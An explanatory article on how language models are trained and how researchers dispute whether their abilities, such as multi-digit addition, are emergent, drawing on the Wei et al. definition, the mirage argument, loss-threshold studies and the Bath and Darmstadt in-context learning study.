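# Do language models understand, and do they gain new abilities? How the answers depend on definitions

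## How language models are trained, and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Developers first train these models on enormous quantities of writing, then train them further to answer people instead of merely continuing their sentences. The models can write essays and working software and do well in university entrance tests, but researchers disagree about how to describe this. Some say that the models understand language, or that they have gained abilities for which nobody trained them. Others say that they only recombine patterns from their training text. Much of the disagreement is about words, because "understand", "ability" and "new" each have several definitions, and the same test result can mean yes under one definition and no under another. The choice of definition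 has consequences. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), a press release about a study of new abilities, announced that language models cannot acquire new skills and therefore pose no existential threat.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Words and numbers are not always split at sensible places. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, treats 940 as one token but splits 941 into two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think this largely explains why language models can have difficulty with longer sums.

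Suppose the training text contains the sentence "98 plus 45 is 143". The model receives the first four words and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "143" is a single token and had a probability of 1%, the penalty is about 4.6; at 50% it is about 0.7. The procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, 175 billion of them in GPT-3) in the direction that lowers the penalty, then moves on to more text. The model isn't given labels that identify one sentence as arithmetic and another as gossip. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

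A model with only this training is a base model, and it continues text. Given only "What is 98 plus 45?", it might produce "143", or just as easily "What is 67 plus 21?", because a question on a worksheet is usually followed by another question. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that someone who asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get an explanation of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were a line on some random web page. A useless reply from a base model is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do, because the request may only have looked like the start of the wrong kind of document.

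### The same sum, posed three ways

To get an answer from a base model, one can write a document in which the right answer is the natural continuation. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had the model continue the text "Q: What is 98 plus 45? A:". This is a zero-shot test, because the prompt (the text that the model receives) contains the task but no worked example of it. A few-shot test puts solved cases before the question: "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124. Q: What is 12 plus 31? A: 43. Q: What is 98 plus 45? A:". With one solved case, the test is one-shot. A prompt can also be a plain instruction, such as "Add 98 and 45 and reply with the number only." An instruction without examples is still zero-shot, but it lacks the question-and-answer format, and a base model may well continue it with more instructions.

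Brown and colleagues ran 2,000 random two-digit additions in each of their settings on models of eight sizes, and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. Three of the sizes show the pattern:

| Prompt | 125 million parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.7% | 15.4% | 76.9% |
| One-shot | 2.0% | 73.0% | 99.6% |
| Few-shot (50 solved sums) | 2.0% | 55.5% | 100% |

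The parameters are the same in every row of a column. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15% to 73% when one solved sum was placed before the question. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means that the model does a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. The examples have no effect on the next prompt. More examples do not always help, as the same model did worse with fifty than with one.

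In-context learning may not be learning in the ordinary sense. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states that models can learn to solve new problems from demonstrations. Brown and colleagues were more careful, noting in a footnote that their terms leave open whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises one it encountered in training. For addition, recognition seems more likely, because one solved sum can hardly teach anyone to add, but it does show that the document is a list of correct sums.

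"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" presents an artificial task as stronger evidence of real learning. The model had to recover a word with random symbols between its letters ("s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n"), and GPT-3 got 8% right with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. Since such strings are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, the paper concludes that the model does appear to learn the task on the spot, though it could not rule out that the training data contained the task. The prompt weakens this inference somewhat, because it asked the model to "unscramble the letters" when they were already in order. A single example corrects that misdescription, which may account for some of the gain.

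### From continuing text to answering questions

Instruction tuning makes the examples unnecessary. It trains a base model further on instructions paired with good responses, and in its basic form it uses the same next-token procedure as before. The pairs can be adapted from existing material. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025), for example, describes a method that rewrites 62 public datasets as instructions. A company can also pay people to write the pairs. Either way, the model is trained on a great many texts in which a suitable reply follows a request, so "143" becomes the likely continuation of "What is 98 plus 45?" even when the question stands alone. The tuning data need not contain any sums for this to happen.

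Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores can come from human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI tuned the model on human demonstrations, had people rank several of its outputs, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used the second model's predictions as the reward. In the running example, people might prefer "143" to "133", and perhaps "98 plus 45 is 143" to both. Sums can also be scored without human judges. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a technique for prompts whose answers can be checked. The model attempts the sum, a program compares the final number with 143, and the attempt earns a reward if they match.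 Because no one has to show the model how to reach the answer, some researchers suspect that it could find methods its training text did not contain.

Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth. OpenAI's raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Yet OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the extra training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training and so had little room to teach anything new. This argument rests on plausibility rather than measurement. The raters' preference doesn't settle whether the training added new capabilities either, because people can prefer a model that does what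 they ask to a more capable one that doesn't.

The proportions have also shifted since. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a complete current pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and the intermediate models along with the final ones. Their 32-billion-parameter model spent about 47 days in base training and about nine in the later stages: instruction tuning on worked responses, then tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, then reinforcement learning. (The nine days include repeated runs to find good settings, so they do not convert neatly into a share of computation.)

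Olmo 3's midtraining complicates comparisons of the model before and after tuning. In this phase, the second of three in base training, the model trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and "thinking traces", which are written-out steps of reasoning that precede an answer. The result is still a base model in the sense that it has only been trained to predict the next token, but some of those tokens came from the kind of text used in instruction tuning. If such a base model can already do what the tuned version does, that does not show that plain web text was enough to produce the ability.

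### What guessing would score

A test score means little without the random baseline, which is the average score from blind guessing. On a test with four options per question, the baseline is 25%. The analogy questions that Brown and colleagues took from an American college entrance test had five options, so the baseline was 20%, and GPT-3 scored well above it, at 54% zero-shot. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, every model smaller than the full GPT-3 scored about 33%, which is the random baseline.

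Random guessing on a four-option test of 100 questions will score between about 17% and 33% about 95% of the time, so a score of 30% doesn't show that a model did better than guessing. With 1,000 questions, the range shrinks to about 22% to 28%, and a score of 30% is unlikely to be luck.

For open answers the baseline is much lower. The sum of two whole numbers below 100 can be anything from 0 to 198, and always guessing 99, the most common sum, is right only 1% of the time. The smallest GPT-3 scored 0.7%, no better than guessing. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% zero-shot, which is far above chance but still wrong about five times out of six. Bigoulaeva and colleagues count a task as solvable for a model if the model scores significantly above the random baseline zero-shot. By that standard the 13-billion-parameter model can add, though a teacher would say that it can't.

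The opposite mistake is to treat a chance score as proof that a model has none of the ability being tested. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models can score at chance on some tasks, which makes it hard to tell a better training recipe from a worse one, so they built substitute measures for small models.

### Three questions that people run together

*Does the model understand?* Most philosophers hold that a model understands only if its right answers come from the right kind of process, one that works with what the question is about. For addition, this would be a process that handles tens, units and carrying, and so extends to sums that are new to the model. Some philosophers also require a connection between the model's words and things outside the text.

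The reason to look beyond a system's answers comes from a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. He imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to everything a questioner could possibly say. It would converse as well as a human adult just by looking up replies. Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that such a machine would not be intelligent. They propose treating "it is only a Blockhead" as the default hypothesis about language models, for experiments to refute, though they think the models are more than that. The worry that a model is only retrieving stored answers is still a practical one, because training text sometimes contains a test's exact questions and their answers.

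Brown and colleagues made a rough check of this kind. They searched GPT-3's training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. With many examples in the prompt, the model got 80% of these additions right, so it cannot have copied most of its answers from sums in those two forms. Its mistakes included forgetting to carry a 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than an error in a memorized table. The check is weaker evidence against copying for two-digit sums such as 98 plus 45, because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100 and a large sample of the web could contain many of them.

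Here, a model has an ability if it does the task correctly and reliably, under conditions the tester states, over a range of cases wide enough to rule out luck and memorised answers. The process inside the model doesn't matter. How much help the conditions may include is a matter of definition, and so is whether a system has the ability if it could succeed but isn't trying to. The 13-billion-parameter model's scores of 15% and 73% show how much can depend on the definition.

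*Is the ability new?* Answering yes requires showing that an earlier or smaller model lacked the ability and that this one has it. The earlier or smaller model must also have been tested with a prompt that suits it. Otherwise, the comparison may show only that one model needs examples in its prompt and the other does not.

Blockhead would have every conversational ability and no understanding. A base model may have an ability that goes unnoticed until instruction tuning makes it easy to use, and users will then think it is new. The few results for addition support two interpretations of what scale does. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 15% in the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to 77% in the 175-billion-parameter version, which looks like a new ability. With one solved addition problem in the prompt, accuracy rose from 73% to nearly 100% between the same two models, which looks like an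 improvement in an ability the smaller model already had.

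## Abilities that appear with scale: the 2022 definition and the dispute over metrics

Three-digit addition became the standard example of something that large language models can do and small ones cannot. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) cites a model with 6 billion parameters that got about 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion that got 8%, and one with 175 billion that got 80%. By 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve 96% of a set of grade-school word problems, which are harder than bare sums, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Researchers still disagree about whether the earlier leap from 8% to 80% was a leap in the models' ability or a result of how their answers were scored.

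### What the definition requires

Most later work uses the definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they conclude that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. As models get larger, the score stays near the random baseline up to some size and then rises well above it. Most of their scores came from few-shot prompts, so the Bath study could offer in-context learning as an alternative explanation.

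It is hard to show that a model lacks an ability. The best blind guess at the sum of two whole numbers below 1,000 is 999, which is right once in 1,000 sums. The 6-billion-parameter model's 1% was therefore about ten times better than guessing, though too low to be useful. A low score is also weak evidence about other models of the same size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while Google's PaLM did better than chance with only 62 billion. They suggest better training data and a different architecture as possible reasons. The number of parameters is therefore at best a rough guide to which tasks a model can do.

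By contrast, an ability counts as "present" here if the model does clearly better than chance, even if it usually fails. Wei and colleagues date three-digit addition and subtraction to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which still got 92% of additions wrong, according to the figures above.

Emergent abilities are supposed to be unpredictable because small models all score at chance, which leaves no trend in the scores to extend. Some other measurement could still show a trend. Wei and colleagues checked the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks, meaning the training penalty described earlier, computed here on the right answer. The loss improved among small models even where their scores were flat, but it did not show at what size the scores would rise sharply. An emergent ability in their sense is therefore unpredictable from the score itself, and the definition leaves open whether other measurements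 could predict it.

A model's failure at a task also doesn't reliably predict that a larger model will fail. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance with one example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, but PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed.

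### How a steady rise can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues warned that exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, may make a series of small gains look like a sudden one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built a general argument on this point. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all five are right is p to the fifth power.

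| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The first and third columns change at a fairly even pace, while the middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Three models from one family with token accuracies of 40%, 60% and 95% would score 1%, 8% and 77%, almost exactly matching the recorded results for three-digit addition.

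Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size through the loss. In many model families, the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, roughly as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is a negative number. The chance of a correct token is then e^(−loss), and the chance of L correct tokens in a row is e^(−L × loss). None of these formulas contains a threshold. The apparent jump is steeper and occurs at a larger model size when the answer is longer.

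Five tokens is too many for three-digit addition in GPT-3, which often packs several digits into one token. If the typical answer took two tokens, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters would correspond to token accuracies of about 10%, 28% and 89%. Going from 6 to 13 billion parameters is slightly more than one doubling, and going from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four, so token accuracy would have risen by about 16 percentage points per doubling in both stretches. Three data points and a guess about tokens prove very little, but they show how easily the famous curve becomes a nearly straight line when token accuracy is plotted against doublings in size. Without data between 13 and 175 billion parameters, we can't tell whether the rise there was sudden.

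Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. A model usually gets the point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. A model that gives the right option 30% and a wrong one 32% gets nothing, but it would get full marks if the two figures were swapped. If many answers change from wrong to right at about the same model size, the average score jumps even though the probabilities have barely changed.

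Short tests add to the effect. A model that gets one sum in 500 right will score zero on a 100-question test about four times out of five, so a researcher may record the ability as absent.

The calculation assumes that token errors are independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. When a model adds numbers, for example, one mishandled carry can make several digits wrong. If the tokens of an answer are always either all right or all wrong, exact match equals p and does not hide any gradual improvement. How much of a given jump the argument explains therefore depends on how errors cluster, which cannot be determined from the formula alone.

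Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four sizes of GPT-3 and InstructGPT that the public could then query. They gave the models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, with two solved examples in each prompt, and scored the same answers with two metrics. As model size increased, performance on the longer answers jumped under exact match but improved steadily under token edit distance, which counts how many tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match.

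For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published scores. Of the BIG-Bench results that Wei had labelled emergent, over 92% used either exact match or multiple-choice grading. Those are also the usual ways to mark a test, so the figure means little without the corresponding share for non-emergent results. Their experiment with image classifiers was more convincing. They took small networks whose accuracy per image rose gradually, gave credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly, and obtained a curve that looks just like that of a published emergent ability.

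### Does the smoother metric measure addition?

Berti and colleagues object to the choice of token edit distance. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, the answer 2724 is only one replacement away from the correct one, yet it is wrong by 7,000. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) makes the same objection with 10 plus 11, where a metric that adds up the errors digit by digit treats 22 and 11 as equally good answers, although 22 is much closer to 21. It is possible to find a smooth metric by ignoring how a task works. A small model might get a better edit distance without learning to add, just by learning that sums of four-digit numbers have four or five digits.

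The objection refutes the claim that the ability to add improved smoothly, but not the weaker claim that the models' outputs changed smoothly and exact-match scoring turned this into a jump in accuracy. Berti and colleagues also note that the accuracy curves from the larger test look smooth partly because their vertical axis is logarithmic. On an ordinary axis, accuracy on the longer answers goes from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size.

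They also point to jumps under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. But a jump in BLEU is weak evidence of a sudden gain in ability, because Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU drops sharply when the error rate per token rises only a little.

### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

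Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence against the mirage argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared performance on 12 datasets with each model's training loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small with a lot of training or large with less.

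On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of about 11%. The four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), a similar Chinese exam, and two sets of grade-school word problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. The metrics were the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in LaMDA. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random one averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 without knowing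 any more about the answers. The score can therefore improve steadily just because a model becomes less overconfident. Du and colleagues found no improvement beyond 0.75 until the loss fell below the threshold.

They did not run this check on the word problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain the results there. Past the threshold, performance climbed gradually, which fits the description in Wei and colleagues (near chance, then well above it) better than the one that Schaeffer and colleagues criticize, which requires a sharp change.

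Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models lack at higher training loss but have at lower loss. This definition accounts for small models that outperform large ones because they were trained longer. It only works within a model family, though, because losses on different training texts are not comparable.

Berti and colleagues report another such threshold, found by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the mix, a model memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition was visible in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not produce it.

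### One training run per size

Graphs of emergence usually show a single training run at each size. But training involves chance, because it starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this chance by training 200 small models at each of several sizes to add long numbers. The models were trained on sums of up to 35 digits and then tested on adding numbers of 40 digits.

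At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer sums and one that mostly failed, although only the random seed differed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped. A researcher who does only one run will probably see the most common result.

Suppose training succeeds 20% of the time for the smallest model, 50% for the next and 80% for the largest. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 32% chance of seeing two failures followed by a success, which looks like an emergent ability, and an 8% chance of seeing three successes, which does not.

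Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and still found two groups, so the split did not come from exact match. On this task each model either learned the method or failed to, as believers in emergence would expect. But there was no single size at which the method became learnable for every run. Some minimum size was necessary (models with one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were), but this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

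The evidence from real language models is more limited. Training a language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset their final layers to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the half-billion-parameter model split into runs that scored near 0% and runs that scored 25% or more. Since random guessing would score 25%, the split mainly separates runs that learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer from runs that did not, and is weaker evidence of differences in knowledge or reasoning.

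In *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities*, as Berti and colleagues describe it, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed many models instead of many runs: 1,186 from a public leaderboard on six tests, and 4,569 on six harder ones. They fitted curves of score against size, allowing for differences in architecture. None of the twelve tests showed a sharp transition. Scores levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones, and on three of the harder tests they then declined.

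This is good evidence that there is no universal model size at which an ability suddenly appears, but weak evidence against jumps in individual models. If one family jumps at 3 billion parameters and another at 30 billion, a curve fitted to both will rise gradually, and the fitting method already tends to produce smooth curves. Zhao and colleagues found the same thing on a small scale, where the average over all runs rose smoothly but single runs did not.

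### A mechanism instead of a curve

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think the debate about curves misses what "emergence" means in other sciences. Temperature, pressure and volume give a compressed description of a gas. A physicist who knows them can predict how the gas will behave, and details about individual molecules add nothing to the prediction. Krakauer and colleagues want a similar description of a language model, with a small set of internal variables that explains its behaviour and makes the individual weights irrelevant to predicting it.

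For addition, the variables might be the digits in each column and the carry. Researchers would have to find these variables inside the network, show that changing the carry changes the answer accordingly, and show that the variables predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, without reference to its billions of parameters.

An accuracy curve, whether smooth or abrupt, cannot meet this demand because it shows only how often the answers are right. A model that looks up memorised sums and a model that carries digits could have identical scores at every size. Krakauer and colleagues set an especially high standard for language models because these train on human writing, so an impressive output may get its structure from that text rather than from any reorganisation inside the network. Berti and colleagues adopt the criterion and report that interpretability research has begun to supply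 such evidence for a few abilities. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei catalogued have not been tested against this criterion.

Like Krakauer and colleagues, Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss the nature of emergence. But he applies a less demanding standard and concludes that the models' abilities are genuinely emergent. He argues that an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the network as a whole rather than to any single neuron, and that nobody can derive it from what the neurons do. By that standard, nearly everything a large network does is emergent, including three-digit addition, which Krakauer and colleagues' standard leaves undecided until someone finds the mechanism.

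### Abilities that arrive gradually

One way to handle the disagreement is to include the metric in the definition. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) treats emergence as a property of a model family, a task, a metric and a prompt taken together. Under this definition, three-digit addition can, without contradiction, be emergent when scored by exact match but not when scored by edit distance.

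Public accounts of the mirage result went further than the paper. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggested that the result could perhaps end the concern about unpredictable models with emergent capabilities. In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot display emergent abilities. Their argument is about how abilities appear. If it is right, forecasters can make better predictions by tracking the loss or the accuracy per token, provided they know in advance which task to track.

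The model that got 80% of three-digit sums right could add, even if its token accuracy had risen smoothly. Exact match is also the right measure for many purposes, because one wrong digit spoils an invoice and one wrong line can stop a program. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and the steps fail independently, a model with 95% reliability per step completes the task 8% of the time, while a model with 99% reliability completes it 61% of the time. A small, smooth improvement in each step can therefore turn a task that a model usually fails into one that it usually completes.

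## The 2024 Bath and Darmstadt study that found no new abilities

Most of the scores behind the 2022 list of emergent abilities came from prompts that contained solved examples. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and three colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath asked how much of the models' success was due to the examples. They tested models with and without examples in the prompt, and with and without instruction tuning. They concluded that without examples or instruction tuning, models show no new reasoning abilities, however large they are. Most objections to the study concern what the researchers count as an ability.

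### Taking away the examples

Lu and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments. Berti and colleagues report that the study covered 22 tasks and four model families: GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon. *Linkpost*, a post on the forum LessWrong summarising the 2023 preprint, adds that the 18 models had between 60 million and 175 billion parameters, and that earlier work had labelled 14 of the tasks emergent.

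They needed that many because a model's success on a test usually has several possible causes. Suppose a small base model fails a logic test without examples, and a large instruction-tuned model passes it with five examples in the prompt. This comparison can't show whether size, instruction tuning or the examples made the difference, so Lu and colleagues varied them separately. If scores rise with size even in base models that get no examples, size alone is enough. If scores rise with size only when the prompt contains examples, larger models may just be better at using examples.

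The 2024 study's scoring was more lenient than exact match. Bigoulaeva and colleagues, all three of whom worked on that study, say they took their scoring method from it and that the method can recognise a correct answer worded differently from the official one. A base model could therefore still get credit if it surrounded the right answer with rambling text.

Without examples, the models did only marginally better than random guessing, according to Berti and colleagues. The two exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, a quiz that a model can pass from memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests whether a model can handle the grammar of invented words. Likewise, according to the forum summary, only two of the 14 supposedly emergent tasks still looked emergent. Instruction-tuned models that also got examples improved with size, as Wei and colleagues had found.

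### Memory, language skill and in-context learning

Lu and colleagues explain the Hindu Knowledge results by memory and the Nonsense Word Grammar results by linguistic proficiency. They explain the rest by in-context learning, including the results on tasks that seem to need reasoning. The University of Bath's press release gives the example of questions about social situations, which models can answer without being trained to. Earlier research took this as a sign that the models "know" about social situations, whereas Lu and colleagues attribute it to in-context learning.

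Instruction-tuned models are a difficulty for this explanation because they solve many tasks without examples. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi describe the 2024 study's response in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025). Harish Tayyar Madabushi, of the University of Bath, co-wrote both papers. The tasks that instruction-tuned models solved without examples overlapped heavily with those that models solved through in-context learning. Lu and colleagues inferred that the same mechanism is behind both, and that after instruction tuning a plain request can trigger it.

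The overlap is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because easy tasks would produce an overlap even if the two kinds of model worked differently. Two students who use different methods in an exam will still mostly get the same questions right, because some questions are easier than others. The same authors later ran a more direct test, comparing each tuned model with its own base version.

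The preprint, as quoted in the forum summary, also distinguishes the ability to follow instructions from the "inherent ability to solve a problem". A model that only follows instructions will produce output that fits the request but may make no sense, and the preprint gives hallucination (fluent but false statements) as an example. The summary's writer admitted to being confused by the distinction, and the example does little to clarify it. A student who invents a date in a history essay is unreliable but may still be able to reason about history.

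### What the definition leaves out

The distinction is easier to see in how the study classifies successes.

| | No examples in the prompt | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Could count as an emergent ability, unless memory or language skill explains it | Counts as in-context learning |
| Instruction-tuned model | Counts as in-context learning triggered by the request | Counts as in-context learning |

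Only a base model tested without examples could show an emergent ability under this definition. Wei and colleagues allowed examples, so the same scores can show emergent abilities under their definition but not under this one.

A success also doesn't count if the model was trained directly on the task. In a reply to readers on LessWrong, Tayyar Madabushi imagined a model trained on thousands of sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. He wrote that if the model does this very well, it has the "computational capability" for the task, but this is no sign of emergent reasoning, and the model would probably do badly on other tasks that require logic. That model has an ability by the ordinary standard of doing a task correctly and reliably, but not one that goes beyond its training, which is what Lu and colleagues were looking for.

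Taking away the examples removes a possible source of the answer, but it also removes a base model's clearest sign that an answer is wanted. One would therefore expect a score near chance both from a model that cannot reason and from one that can but doesn't recognise the task. TU Darmstadt's press release, *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024), says that there is "no evidence" of complex thinking, which is consistent with such a score. The Bath release goes further and says that the tests "clearly demonstrated the absence" of emergent complex reasoning, which would follow only if a model with the ability would have passed.

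Two-digit addition is a harder case for the study's definition. GPT-3 is a base model, and its zero-shot accuracy on this task rose from chance level to 77% as model size increased. That looks like an emergent ability even by the strict standard. Lu and colleagues could reply that the model had memorised the sums, or that the letters "Q" and "A" in the prompt partly served as an example. Both replies are reasonable, but if memory, language skill and hints in the prompt can all serve as explanations, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

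Bonial and colleagues propose that models extrapolate from patterns in their training data, and that the prompt determines which patterns they use. The theory would be incomplete, they write, if a model could still apply what it had learned to new problems when the prompt had been altered so that those patterns could not help. Their main evidence that models fail this test is work by Wu and colleagues (2024), who gave models familiar tasks with one rule changed. One task was addition in base nine, where a carry happens at nine instead of ten, so 14 plus 15 makes 30. Accuracy fell consistently under the changed rules but stayed above chance.

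Bonial and colleagues conclude that the models cannot carry their knowledge over to a new setting. Wei and colleagues counted an ability as present if a model scored well above chance. Most people would also do worse in base nine than in base ten, but we wouldn't normally say they cannot add.

### Is in-context learning itself an ability?

Lu and colleagues attribute most of the models' apparent reasoning to in-context learning. One objection is that learning a task from a few examples is itself a remarkable ability, and far more general than adding or answering questions about parties. Tayyar Madabushi agreed with a reader on LessWrong that in-context learning is the only new ability that language models seem to display. But he declined to call it emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, because it seems to grow with scale and is therefore predictable.

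The addition scores show this growth. One solved sum raised the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3's score by 58 percentage points but barely helped the smallest version, although the example gave both the same information.

The examples in a prompt also seem insufficient to explain a model's success. Bonial and colleagues gave the base version of LLaMA 3, with 70 billion parameters, the text "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", and it answered 12. The rule is to add the numbers and then add one. Nobody stated this rule, and correct sums in the training text would have led the model to answer 11. In another case, models learned from a single definition that "winking at pringles" means indulging in frivolity, and could then interpret new sentences containing the phrase. Bonial and colleagues use these cases to argue against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only produce the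 most likely next word.

Bonial and colleagues still don't accept that this is advanced reasoning. They borrow a scale from educational psychology that runs from remembering to understanding to applying. A pupil who has learned what a verb is and can pick out verbs in familiar sentences understands the idea, while a linguist who works out the parts of speech of an unknown language applies it. The researchers argue that when a user supplies examples, the user has already found the relevant generalisation and the model only has to follow it. They would reserve the word "ability" for applying and call the rest "task competence".

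This argument fits some tasks better than others. One of their own illustrations is a puzzle about five books on a shelf:

- The red book is to the right of the gray one.
- The black book is to the left of the blue one.
- The blue book is to the left of the gray one.
- The purple book is second from the right.

The order must be black, blue, gray, purple, red. According to Bonial and colleagues, base models fail at such puzzles without examples but can solve them with examples. The examples show that the text is a list of puzzles with correct answers, and perhaps how such puzzles work, but they are about other shelves and don't include the black book's position on this one. Something in the model still has to get from the four clues to the answer.

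Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025) that is better evidence for the dependence on in-context learning than the overlap between tasks. Elhady and colleagues further trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one on Basque text alone and the other on a mixture of Basque and 20% English. The two became almost equally good at predicting Basque text. But within the first 2,000 training steps, the Basque-only version lost nearly all its capacity for in-context learning, as measured on small symbol puzzles without natural language, while the mixed version kept over 94% of it. The mixed version's accuracy on multiple-choice tests in Basque then jumped by eight points, while the Basque-only version's never rose much.

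This supports Lu and colleagues, since the new ability appeared only in models that kept in-context learning. But the Basque-only model's parameters had also changed much more, so it may have lost other things the tests required. The experiment also makes it odd to speak of "just" in-context learning. If a model can have in-context learning, lose it, and then do worse at other tasks, it is as real a property of the model as anything an arithmetic test measures.

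### Explaining an ability without explaining it away

Even if Lu and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the model could still have the ability. People who add long numbers by following a procedure they learned from a teacher's examples can still add. An explanation shows that a model lacks an ability only if it implies that the model will fail where something with the ability would succeed. Memorisation implies this, because a model that has only memorised sums will fail on sums it has not seen, but in-context learning implies it only if it breaks down when the new problem differs from the examples.

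Bonial and colleagues say that it does break down, because models must always perform tasks in ways that closely resemble the examples. They also point to research on pattern completion. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that if a random token A is followed by a random token B, and A then appears again, models will continue with B. Models can't have memorized the sequence, since it is random. But Niu and colleagues (2025) found that models do this less well when the tokens are rare in the training data, so the procedure is only partly general.

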